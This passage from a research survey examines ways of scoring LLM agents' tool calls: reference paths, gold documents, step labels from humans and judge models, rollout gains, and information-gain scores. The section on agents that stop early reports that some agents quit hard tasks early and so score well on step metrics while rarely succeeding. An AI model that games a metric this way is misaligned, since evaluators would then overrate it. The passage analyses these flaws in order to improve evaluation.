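The marks are more convincing as a measure of the whole search. Liu, Zhu and colleagues calculated the share of marked documents that each agent found within its first 25 steps. Across the six agents, this recall correlated almost perfectly with final-answer accuracy ($r=0.99$), while the amount of text the agents accumulated hardly correlated with it ($r=0.16$). The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median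 of 33.

Six agents is a small sample, and the same correlation might appear simply because better models both search and answer better. Comparing agents on the same questions addresses part of this problem. On 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others didn't, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Better agents may still be overrepresented among those that found the document, but so wide a gap is hard to explain unless the document itself helped. Recall also accounted statistically for 56–60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b. The pattern held in a smaller test of four agents on the open web, where a language model judged the evidence instead of human annotators.

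The marks seem sound, since GPT-4o answered 87.4% of the questions correctly when Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave it the gold documents directly. It still got the rest wrong, so finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer. For one agent, Kimi K2.6, 52% of failed runs had already retrieved at least one gold document. Run D failed in this way, since the agent had retrieved a page naming Copenhagen. Document labels give its search credit, but path credit does not.

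Annotators can also mark facts instead of documents. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *VisSearch-Bench*, wrote 204 tasks that combine web search with images, and for each task listed the "critical states", meaning the intermediate results a solver needs to establish. If an agent gets $|R_i|$ of the $m_i$ critical states in task $i$ right, its Process Score over $N$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|R_i|}{m_i}.$$

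Two agents that establish the same facts by different routes get the same score. For the Opera House question, the critical states would be that Utzon was the architect and that he was born in Copenhagen.

However, Wu and colleagues read these states from the agent's final response, so an agent gets the same credit whether it looked the facts up or remembered them. GPT-5.5's Process Score was 22.6% without any tools and 49.5% with search. Run B could therefore earn full credit by stating two facts it already knew. Scoring tool calls would require looking for the facts in the tool outputs instead, which would give Run B no credit and the other three runs full credit.

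### Valid routes that the reference leaves out

The main objection to references is that they penalise an agent for solving the problem in a way the annotator didn't think of. Song and colleagues roughly measure how often this happens. People judged that one agent fulfilled 54.5% of music-player requests, but only 49.1% of its runs contained the reference path. So at least 5.4% of the requests succeeded by another route. The true figure may be higher, because some runs that contained the path may still have failed.

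A poor match is harder to interpret when the agent could have answered without its tools. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest final-answer accuracy, at 66%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the experts' paths more closely but answered only 51% correctly. GPT-5 may have found good routes of its own. But models with no tools at all got about 37% of the questions right, so some of GPT-5's correct answers may have depended little on its calls. LLaMA-4 answered 45% correctly with a prefix match of only 1.7%, and it made fewer than a third as many calls as the experts. Valid routes missing from the reference can hardly explain a gap that large, but the match score alone can't distinguish an agent with an original method from one that guessed well.

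Following the reference more closely doesn't reliably improve answers either. When Feng and colleagues added guidance on the solution steps to each question, the prefix match rose for all 13 models. Final-answer accuracy rose for seven, fell for five and stayed the same for one. On questions about ordinary photographs, even agents that chose the experts' tools sometimes got a wrong result because the image-recognition tools made mistakes.

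Several remedies make a reference less narrow. A graph can show which calls depend on each other and leave the order of the rest open, which handles the independent lookups that *EnvFactory* describes. An automaton can cover several complete routes. Both are practical when the tools accept a limited set of arguments, such as the three plants a farm robot might water. Nobody can list every useful web search in advance, so for those tasks it makes more sense to mark documents or facts instead of calls. Extra references can also come from runs that ended in the right answer, but this risks bringing back path credit's errors, because a lucky run would become a reference.

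Michelakis and colleagues generate extra references automatically. They take the agent's own path and either delete each harmful call or replace it with a lookup that is allowed at that point. If the repaired path reaches a state on a golden path, they add the remaining steps. Suppose the golden path is A, B, C and the agent calls A, B, X, C, where X is harmful. The agent scores 0.75 against the golden path and 0.78 against the repaired path A, B, B, C, in which a permitted repeat of B replaces X. The method raised Path Correctness for seven of their eight models, including from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the standard now depends partly on what the agent did, which weakens the main advantage of a reference.

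Benchmark designers can also change the questions instead of the reference. For *VisSearch-Bench*, Wu and colleagues discarded tasks that an agent could solve by a shorter route than the intended one or without the key visual evidence. This makes it safer to assume that a correct solution passes through the marked states. The resulting scores are a weaker guide to performance on everyday questions, many of which have shortcuts.

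### Calls that follow a mistake

References would have another weakness even if they included every valid route. Suppose an agent mistakenly looks up the designer of the Harbour Bridge, doesn't notice the error, and then searches for that engineer's birthplace. The second search is a sensible continuation of the first, but neither matches the reference, so both are marked wrong. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* measured how much of a model's score is lost after a mistake and found that the scoring rule causes much of the loss.

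The study used artificial tasks with up to eight calls in a row. At each step the model holds a whole number, chooses a tool according to whether the number is odd or even, and passes the number to that tool. The tool returns a new number, calculated as

$$(a\cdot x+b) \bmod M,$$

where $x$ is the number it received and the constants $a$ and $b$ are hidden from the model. The reference gives the correct tool and number for every step.

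Each model did the tasks under two conditions. In the clean condition, the researchers gave it a correct history before each step, whatever it had done earlier. In the free-running condition, the model had to build on its own previous calls. If $p$ is the share of correct calls in the clean condition and $g$ the share in the free-running one, the loss from earlier mistakes is

$$L=1-\frac{g}{p}.$$

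The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the loss growing with the length of the chain, until it levels off:

| Calls in the chain | Clean ($p$) | Free-running ($g$) | Loss ($L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 14.5% |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 39.1% |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 68.0% |

Accuracy in the clean condition falls only slightly, so the longer history can't be the main cause. A second small model, allam-2-7b, lost 68.4% at six calls. The roughly 70% figure comes from these two models alone. Three larger models made few mistakes or none, so they had little error to carry into later calls. Llama-3.3-70B lost 19% at six calls, and Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 free-running steps.

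The position of an error also matters, because a mistake on the last call can't affect any later calls. In chains of four calls, six of Llama-3.3-70B's seven errors came on the last call, so the model seemed almost unaffected by earlier mistakes until the researchers tested longer chains.

In 869 attempts across all the models, no call made after a mistake matched the reference. After a wrong call, the model has a different number from the reference, and it can't work out the reference's next number without the hidden constants. It could match the reference again only by chance, with odds of about 1 in 100,000 at each step. A model that corrected a fifth of its mistakes would therefore get the same score as one that never corrected any.

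The size of the loss therefore follows almost entirely from how often the model makes a first mistake. If no call after a mistake can count, the chance of a correct call at step $t$ is

$$g_t=p_t\prod_{j<t}p_j .$$

For a model that is right 57.2% of the time at every step of a six-call chain, this formula gives an average loss of about 62%, which is most of the 68.6% loss that Llama-3.1-8B showed. The researchers also used a statistical fit to estimate how much a mistake damages later calls, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates were 0.92 and 0.73 for the two small models, although the scoring rule fixed the true value at 1. The usual checks on the fit did not reveal the error.

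*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* rescored the saved outputs to separate the real effect of an earlier mistake from the effect of the scoring rule. It gave credit to any call that correctly continued from the number the model actually had. Scored this way, an earlier mistake reduced the chance of a correct call by about 15% for Llama-3.1-8B (uncertainty range 2–27%) and 32% for allam-2-7b (7–50%), far below the 100% reduction that the fixed reference imposes.

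The problem is less severe when an agent can start again. In run C, the agent returns to the right building and then makes both reference calls, so precision and Correct Path Rate reflect its recovery, but a prefix match does not. Agents could not recover this way in the artificial tasks, and the study leaves open how far its results apply to calls in ordinary language.

Scoring each call by how well it continues from the agent's own situation also has drawbacks. Agents are harder to compare because there is no longer a single right call at each step, and an agent can score highly even if it fails the task. An agent that looks up the wrong engineer and then his birthplace would get credit for the second search. A program can decide whether a call continues correctly when the task uses whole numbers, but for a web search someone has to read the transcript and judge what a sensible next step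 would have been.

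## The view that each call should be judged in its context

Judging a call in its context means asking whether it was a sensible and useful next step, given what the agent knew when it made it. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to name the paternal grandfather of a French nobleman, Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. The agent searches for his father and finds the right man, but then gives the father's name as the answer. Path credit marks the search as incorrect, although it was a good first step and the mistake came afterwards. A reference path with one search per generation would credit the search, but would give nothing to an agent that looked for a family tree showing both generations. Someone who reads the transcript can see that both approaches make sense.

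The main argument for this view is that an agent chooses its calls but not what its tools return. The best available search may still lead to an offline page, while a careless one may find the answer by chance. A score based on results therefore mixes the quality of the agent's decisions with its luck. A judge who reads the calls in context can also credit an agent for noticing a mistake and changing course, which can't be seen in the final answer and may be penalized under a strict reference. The drawback is that a person or a model has to judge every call.

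The practice of judging each step developed in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first wrong step. Tool-using agents often recover from a wrong step, so anyone who adapts the method to them has to decide how to label the steps that follow it.

### What to do after a mistake

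In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), an agent works on each question with up to 11 tools, including web search, a calculator and Python. After each step, an annotator marks the agent's reasoning, choice of tool and input as correct or incorrect, where "correct" means a reasonable action towards the final answer. The annotator rewrites anything incorrect, and the agent continues from the rewritten version. The dataset has 485 questions and 1,731 step labels.

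Under this procedure, the outcome can't sway the annotator's first label for a step, because the run doesn't have one yet. Each step also follows a correct history, so an earlier mistake can't lower its label. But the finished run is no longer one the agent would have produced alone. In run C of the Opera House example, an annotator would have replaced the search about the Harbour Bridge, and the agent would never have had the chance to correct itself. Scoring a new agent this way would also require annotators to work through every question with it.

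Fan and colleagues label runs after they have ended, and use three labels:

- **+1** for a step that is factually correct and clearly advances the task, which includes noticing and correcting an earlier error.
- **0** for a reasonable step with little or no effect, such as opening a valid address that returns an error.
- **−1** for a step that is wrong or counterproductive, such as misreading a result or repeating a failed call without changing anything important.

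The neutral label is meant to keep agents from losing credit for necessary exploration. Under Fan and colleagues' error-propagation rule, every step that depends on a wrong step also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent looks up the designer of the Harbour Bridge by mistake and then looks up that engineer's birthplace, both searches get −1, as they would against a fixed reference. The rule reduces disagreement between annotators but loses some of the appeal of judging each call in context.

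Fan and colleagues tested the rule by having models label eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA questions, then using the labels to help pick one attempt per question. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked a correct attempt 64.2% of the time with the rule and 50.9% when it judged each step independently. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview also did better with the rule (58.5% against 52.8%), while DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning did worse (49.1% against 52.8%). These percentages are all multiples of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 questions, and the largest gap is seven questions. The test also favours labels that predict the outcome of a run, which is a different goal from judging each call fairly.

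Ma and colleagues ask two yes-or-no questions about each call. Necessity, $s_{\text{ne}}$, is 1 if the call contributes real progress and 0 if, for example, the agent already had the information. Quality, $s_{\text{q}}$, is 1 if the agent used the tool properly, which for a search means a clear and precise query. The label is the product,

$$s=s_{\text{ne}}\cdot s_{\text{q}},$$

so a well-worded search for something irrelevant scores 0, and so does a badly worded search for something essential. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the whole run and answers both questions. The standard for quality is strict, because a slightly ambiguous query gets a 0 even if it would probably return something useful.

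The necessity test is strict too. In an example that Ma and colleagues give the model, an agent checks a formula by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 with a program, then writes a second program that gets the same sum another way. The first call is correct and the second is redundant. When they trained agents on each half of the label separately, those trained on quality alone performed worst, probably because they called their tools too often, so a score that ignores necessity seems to leave out something important.

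### Applying the labels to the four runs

The table gives one reading of the four Opera House runs under Fan and colleagues' scheme.

| Run | Labels for the calls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1 | Each search finds a fact that the question requires |
| B | −1, −1 | Neither ticket prices nor ferry times have any bearing on the question |
| C | −1, +1, +1 | The first search is about the wrong structure, and the second corrects the error |
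| D | +1, +1 | Both searches are sound, and the −1 falls on the final answer instead |

Six of the nine calls get +1, the same number as by inspection. But a lenient annotator might call run B's searches harmless and label them 0. If neutral steps then counted as acceptable, tool-invocation accuracy would be 8 out of 9, or 89%, instead of 67%. Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels partly to postpone deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. Anyone who wants a single accuracy figure has to decide eventually, and should report the choice.

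### Keeping track of what the agent knew

A judge who has to work out what an agent knew at step 12 of a long transcript can easily lose track. *Beyond the Final Answer* proposes a method called TRACE, which keeps this information in a list called the evidence bank. After each call, the program adds an entry $e_t$ containing the tool, its input and its output. The bank after step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_t=\{e_1,e_2,\dots,e_t\}.$$

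A judge model uses the bank in two ways. To detect hallucination, it checks whether the agent's reasoning at step $t$ follows from $\mathcal{E}_{t-1}$, the evidence gathered before that step. If $H_t$ is 1 when the reasoning is unsupported and 0 otherwise, the hallucination rate for a run of $n$ steps is

$$H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}H_t .$$

To measure efficiency, the judge waits until the run is over and picks out $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, the smallest set of entries from which one could work out the final answer. Efficiency is the share of entries that belong to this set:

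$$\text{Eff}=\frac{|\mathcal{E}_{\min}|}{|\mathcal{E}_n|}.$$

Run A scores 2/2, run B 0/2 and run C 2/3. Run D gets no efficiency score in the main version of TRACE, which measures efficiency only for runs with correct answers. The three successful runs needed 4 of their 7 entries, which equals $1-f$, where $f$ is the false-credit rate of 3/7 from the analysis of path credit. Efficiency can therefore estimate what share of path credit is undeserved, but it gives no information about sound calls on failed runs.

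If the agent relies on its own memory instead of the evidence bank, TRACE also counts that as hallucination. Run B's "Copenhagen" would count as unsupported, although it is true. This rule makes sense for testing whether an agent bases its work on its tools, but the word "hallucination" usually suggests a falsehood.

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the agent's knowledge more briefly. It gives each turn of a search agent's run one point if the evidence is clear and one if it is sufficient to answer the question. An agent should answer when it has both points and keep searching otherwise. By this standard, run B answers too soon. But the paper's separate measure of recovery counts a run as recovered from poor evidence once it either finds good evidence or produces a correct answer. Run B would count as a recovery, so this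 measure reintroduces the false credit that step labels should avoid.

### Hindsight and foresight

TRACE measures hallucination based on what the agent had found before a step, and efficiency based on how the run turned out. The two measures can therefore give conflicting judgements of the same call.

Suppose run A had begun by trying to search the Opera House's official website, but the site was offline. The call would have been a good choice given what the agent knew, even though it contributed nothing. Suppose also that run B's search for ticket prices had happened to return a page with a short history of the building, including Utzon's name. That call would still have been a poor choice, even though it supplied a key fact.

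*Beyond the Final Answer* describes a real case in which an agent based on GPT-4.1 had already found the key information, the name "Regency Cafe", but made one more call to be careful. The call didn't affect the answer, so it lowered the agent's efficiency. If the first result had been wrong, the same check might have prevented a wrong answer.

*Agent-Editing World Model* shows how hard it is to predict, before an agent acts, how the action will be judged in hindsight. A model with access to a whole successful run labels each action as critical if it fills an important gap, exploratory if it reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible idea, and noisy if it contributes little or leads in the wrong direction. Other models then predict each label from only what was visible before the action. The researchers score these predictions by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label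 and averages the result over the three labels.

A model trained for the task scored 70.5%, and the best general-purpose model scored 59.9%. Searches were the hardest, at 60.9% for the trained model and about 51% for the best general-purpose one. This is not surprising, because the result of a web search depends heavily on what is online. Some of the shortfall comes from the limits of the models, and some from facts that nobody could have known before the call. The results can't separate the two, but an agent deserves blame only for the first kind of error. The paper recognises that an action can seem reasonable and still turn out not to be useful, and that each label describes just one way the run could have continued.

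The labels also come from models, and they cover only successful runs, so they can't show how many good calls failed runs contain. Even so, 60.0% of the annotated search actions were labelled noisy.

Telling a judge model to avoid hindsight may not be enough to prevent it. Fan and colleagues tell their judge models to assess each step using only the information available at that point, but they also show them the complete run and ask whether it succeeded. Hiding the later steps would be safer, and Nath and colleagues did this in effect by labelling each step before the next one existed. That approach is better for judging an agent's decisions, but finding wasted calls requires the later steps.

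### How well models judge

Human labels are too expensive for routine use, so most researchers who score calls in context rely on models. The standard for these models is agreement with people, who don't always agree with each other. Fan and colleagues' two experts gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. To allow for agreement by chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

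where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from guessing in the same proportions. The experts' kappa was 0.767, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of steps.

These experts could see labels suggested by three models. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions introduced little bias. The five-point drop could mean that the suggestions influenced the experts somewhat, or just that labelling is harder without help. Either way, a model that agreed with the labels much more than 85–90% of the time would do better than people.

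None of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested came close to exceeding that range. The table shows some of them. "Thinking" models write out extended reasoning before they answer. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly located the first wrong step.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
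| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5-Thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The best judge was only a few points short of the second group of annotators. The lower scores are worse than they look, because the published step counts suggest that a judge that gave every step +1 would score about 60%. Seven of the 20 models, all of them open, scored below 59%. For every model, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of runs in each dataset.

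Fan and colleagues looked more closely at the mistakes of the strongest proprietary and open models. Both gave +1 too often. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1 or confused with wrong steps. They also missed small factual errors in long texts and didn't penalise agents for repeating a failed action. Sometimes they rejected a correct step for breaking a rule that didn't exist.

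Newer models will probably do better, and training also helps. After Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled runs, its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

Nath and colleagues set an easier test. They showed a model an incorrect step next to the annotator's rewrite and asked which was better, with half a point for a tie. Guessing would score 50%. The 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 67.5%, and the best, o1-preview, scored 80.2%. Models that scored higher also tended to answer more of the questions correctly ($r=0.63$). The test can't detect a bias towards positive labels, because the judge knows that one of the steps is worse.

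TRACE did better in its own validation. The researchers had GPT-4o insert flaws, such as needless calls, into correct runs, and kept only the examples that three models all accepted as valid. With the evidence bank, the four larger judge models labelled 90–95% of steps correctly for efficiency, compared with 77–90% when they read the plain transcript. The small Llama-3.1-8B improved from 56% to 70%. On a second dataset, the bank changed the larger models' scores by less than two points.

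Flaws inserted on purpose are probably easier to spot than the ones agents produce themselves. On real runs, scores sometimes varied widely between judge models. The efficiency score for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.46 to 0.74.

Shao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75 between three GPT models and human experts, compared with 0.81 among people. They had first reduced the categories from 12 to 8 by removing or merging those on which annotators often disagreed. Removing and merging categories makes the labels more reliable, but the difficult distinctions may matter most for deciding whether a call was correct.

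Higher agreement figures often refer to whole runs. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), the benchmark ToolLLM used ChatGPT to decide whether runs passed, and ChatGPT's decisions matched people's 87.1% of the time. The paper also notes that benchmarks tend to report a single agreement figure from a small sample, without checking how it changes with task difficulty. Such a figure is weak evidence that a model can judge individual calls.

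Judges also differ in whether they are too strict or too lenient. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, the judge passed 34 of 100 runs, while a majority of human experts passed 44. It wrongly passed only two runs but failed 12 that the experts had accepted. Instructions also affect how strict a judge is. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel steps already labelled by fixed rules, with instructions to reject a step only if it was clearly wrong, did damage or repeated an earlier step without progress. On the two datasets where the researchers compared the labels, GPT-5.4 mainly changed negative labels to positive ones. Some of those changes were probably right, since fixed rules can penalise valid alternatives, but they would raise an agent's score whether or not they were right.

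A lenient judge doesn't raise every agent's score equally. Let $p$ be the true share of correct calls, $a$ the share of correct calls that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong calls that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

$$pa+(1-p)b .$$

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct calls and 30% of wrong ones. An agent with a true accuracy of 80% then scores 82%, while one with a true accuracy of 50% scores 62.5%. The weaker agent gains far more, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 19.5. As with path credit, one can estimate $a$ and $b$ from a small sample of human labels and use them to correct the score. The correction is less reliable if the judge is more lenient with some agents than with others.

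### Agents that stop early

An agent's average step score can be unfair even when every label is correct. Among the five agents whose runs Fan and colleagues labelled, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make many mistakes, whereas a stronger agent that kept trying had more chances to make them.

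For example, suppose two agents each make two good calls and then a bad one. The first agent then gives up, with 2 of its 3 calls correct (67%). The second makes three more calls that build on the mistake, notices it, makes three good calls and answers correctly. Under the error-propagation rule, only 5 of its 9 calls are correct (56%), so the agent that solved the problem gets the lower score. If the judge accepted the three dependent calls as sensible continuations, the second agent would have 8 of 9 correct (89%). The rule that makes labels more consistent can therefore also increase the reward for giving up.

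Fan and colleagues present first-error accuracy as a fairer basis for comparison, because the number of steps after the first mistake doesn't affect it. But it measures whether a judge finds the same first error as the human annotators, so it compares judges, not agents. One could compare agents by the step at which each first goes wrong. The two agents in the example would then score the same, since both make their first mistake on the third call. This removes the advantage of stopping after an error, but ignores the second agent's recovery.

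Judging each call in its context can also give a high score to an agent that stops before it makes any mistake. Mistral-7B came close to this when *Beyond the Final Answer* tested it with TRACE. The judges found 99.9% of its steps free of hallucination on average, because it tended to stop when it decided that it couldn't continue. Its overall answer accuracy was 1.5%. The paper suggests combining efficiency with answer accuracy in a weighted product. Such an agent would then score near zero, but the score would no longer measure its calls alone.

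## The view that a call is worth what it adds to the chance of success

Suppose an agent has to find the birthplace of an obscure architect. Its chance of eventually answering correctly is 25% before it searches and 75% after it reads the result. On this view, the search is worth the difference, which is 50 percentage points.

Let $h_{t-1}$ be the record of a run just before a call, and $h_t$ the record once the tool has returned its result. Let $V(h)$ be the chance that a run continued from $h$ ends in a right answer. The gain from the call is

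$$g_t=V(h_t)-V(h_{t-1}).$$

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test for models that judge agents operating desktop software, defines an action as correct if it raises the chance of success, incorrect if it lowers it, and redundant if it leaves it unchanged. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit to an agent's steps, gives a version that takes the logarithm of the chance after the action and subtracts the logarithm of the chance before it, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%.

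Like path credit, this approach needs only final-answer labels, but it scores each call separately, so a good call can earn credit on a failed run and a bad call can lose it on a successful run. *CUARewardBench* contains both kinds among its 182 good and 164 bad actions. Its annotators judged by eye how each action changed the chance of success. They largely left out redundant actions because these did less harm and were harder to identify reliably. This omission is a drawback for scoring tool calls, since run B's searches for ticket prices and ferry times are redundant in this sense.

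### Estimating the gain with rollouts

A rollout is a fresh continuation sampled from a chosen point in a run. One can estimate the gain from a call in four steps:

1. Restore the run to the moment before the call.
2. Let the agent continue to a final answer 16 times, and count the right answers.
3. Restore the run to the moment after the tool returned its result, and do the same.
4. Subtract the first success rate from the second.

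If 4 of the 16 continuations succeed before the call and 12 of 16 after it, the estimated gain is $0.75-0.25=0.50$. According to *The Critical Horizon*, the variance of a success rate from $W$ independent rollouts is $V(1-V)/W$. The standard error of the gain is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{16}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{16}}\approx0.15,$$

so the true gain probably lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

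In run B of the Opera House example, the agent can produce "Copenhagen" from memory. If 12 of 16 continuations started just before its search for ticket prices succeed, and 12 of 16 started just after it also succeed, the gain is zero, although path credit gives the call full marks.

Suppose a much larger number of rollouts gave these chances of success for all four runs:

| Run | At the start | After call 1 | After call 2 | After call 3 | Final answer |
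|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | Right |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | Right |
| C | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Right |
| D | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | – | Wrong |

Five of the nine calls have a positive gain, but six are correct by inspection. The exception is run D's search for Utzon's birthplace, which has no positive gain because the page that names two towns made a wrong answer more likely.

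Whether the agent deserves blame for that page depends on what the score is for. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse a related quantity called the advantage. It replaces $V(h_t)$ with $Q$, the chance of success averaged over everything the tool might have returned. The gain then splits into two parts:

$$g_t=\underbrace{Q-V(h_{t-1})}_{\text{choice of call}}+\underbrace{V(h_t)-Q}_{\text{luck of the result}}.$$

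Repeating the call in each rollout, instead of reusing its first result, estimates the part of its value due to the agent's choice. Run D's search would then get the same credit as the identical search in run A.

Subtracting the earlier chance of success also matters. *AgentPRM* (2025), a method for training models to score agents' steps, includes the chance of success after an action in its score and calls it "promise". Each of run B's useless searches would score 0.75 on promise alone. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage is a valid reward for training, while $Q$ alone can lead to a worse agent.

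### What the gains add up to

If the final answer counts as a last step, the gains along a run cancel until only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_t g_t=Y-V(h_0),$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Run A's gains are 0.05 and 0.15 for the searches and 0.05 for the answer, which add up to $1-0.75$. Run D's add up to $-0.75$, most of it from the answer.

$V(h_0)$ is the agent's accuracy on the question, so the agent's gains average zero over many runs, however good or bad it is. This average therefore can't be used to compare agents. An agent that always searched well and always answered correctly would start with a chance of success of 1. None of its calls could raise that chance, so all of them would be redundant by the inequality in *CUARewardBench*.

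One remedy is to have a single reference agent produce all the continuations, whichever agent made the calls. An agent's average total gain then equals its final-answer accuracy minus the reference agent's, an identity that Jia and colleagues use in their proof. But this again ranks agents by final-answer accuracy, as does path credit averaged per trajectory.

Leaving out the gain from the final answer gives a more useful score, which measures how much the evidence an agent gathered would improve the reference agent's chances. With the figures in the table, runs A and C score 0.20, run B scores 0 and run D scores −0.05.

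However, the result depends on the reference agent. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes rollout labels as highly sensitive to the model that continues the run. A good search adds nothing to the chance of success if that model already knows the answer or is too weak to use what the search found.

### The cost of rollouts and calls that cannot be undone

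Scoring the nine calls in the four runs requires estimates at ten points: the shared start and the point after each call. With 16 rollouts at each point, that is 160 continuations, each of which may contain several tool calls. Smaller gains require many more rollouts. Measuring a gain of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 at each point when the chance of success is near one half.

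Researchers often use far fewer rollouts. *STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to do chores in simulated households and sampled five rollouts per step. It flagged an action as a deviation if its estimated chance of success was lower by any amount than that of the expert action before it. If an action leaves the true chance unchanged at 0.5, two estimates from five rollouts each will still show a drop about 38% of the time. Training can average out some of this noise, but it remains in the score for any single call.

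Extra rollouts from one point also give limited information about other questions. In a test on grade-school mathematics, *The Critical Horizon* found a correlation of about 0.49 between the outcomes of rollouts from the same starting point. With correlation $\rho$, $W$ rollouts are worth only

$$\frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so 16 rollouts are worth about two. They can still measure the gain on one question precisely, but an estimate of how much a type of call helps in general needs many questions.

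Rollouts also require a way to return to an earlier point in the run. This is easy after a search of a fixed collection of documents, because the search doesn't change them. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) points out that deleting such a call from the agent's history is enough to remove it, but deleting the record of a database change does not reverse the change. Sixteen continuations of a run that books a flight could produce sixteen bookings.

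A simulated copy of the environment avoids some of these problems. *BunshinRL* (2026), a system for copying an agent's workspace, explains that copying the files misses any state that running programs hold only in memory. Replaying the earlier calls may give different results because of timing or replies from remote services. Even a perfect copy of the workspace can't undo the sending of an email. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that an agent can only make separate attempts from the beginning when the state can't be saved and restored.

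### A cheaper estimate from the model's confidence

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, avoid rollouts by measuring how strongly a model expects the labelled answer. They show the model the run so far with the documents that the search returned, and calculate the probability it gives to the words of the right answer. They then swap in documents from searches for other questions and calculate it again. The score for the search, which they call information gain, is

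$$\text{IG}_t=\log\pi(a^*\mid\text{real documents})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\pi(a^*\mid\text{random documents}_j),$$

where $a^*$ is the labelled answer, $\pi$ is the model's probability and $N$ is the number of random replacements. The logarithms are averages per word fragment, so long answers don't score lower just for being long. The model never has to write a continuation, and the method added only about 6.4% to training time. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses a related score that compares the probability of the answer before and after each turn.

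A search can earn credit on a failed run because the score doesn't depend on the agent's final answer. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence over several turns, added up the information gain in each of 3,972 runs. The average total was 4.06 for runs with right answers, 2.10 for runs with wrong answers, and 2.97 for runs that failed because they broke the required output format. Path credit would reject every call in these format failures, although many of the agents had found useful evidence. *CIGPO* cautions that the higher figure for right answers may reflect easier questions.

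The score is least reliable when the model already knows the answer. Liang and colleagues found that a well-formed query then scores near zero, or slightly below it if the documents introduce competing facts. They therefore treat any score between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero, and they reduce negative scores to a tenth of their size because full penalties could teach the agent to stop searching. These adjustments make sense for training, but as a measure of tool-invocation accuracy, the score would still give run A's searches no credit if the agent could have answered without them.

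### Agents with and without their tools

Another way to measure what tools add is to run the same agent with and without them. This gives one result for all the calls in a run instead of a score for each call, but it takes few extra runs and doesn't require restoring earlier states.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* made this comparison for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop images or do calculations. In the version without tools, the same model was instructed to reason in text and not write code. The table covers the questions on which each agent used a tool.

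| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Using tools corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Path credit would accept the calls on 61.6% of these questions for DeepEyesV2 and 75.8% for Thyme. But DeepEyesV2 was also right without tools on 85% of those questions, and Thyme on 94%. The study also included a separate model trained without any tool calls. At least one of this model and the agent without tools solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools.

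Some results differ from these averages. On reasoning problems, Thyme's tools corrected 22.0% of answers and spoiled 3.3%, although that result comes from only about 120 cases.

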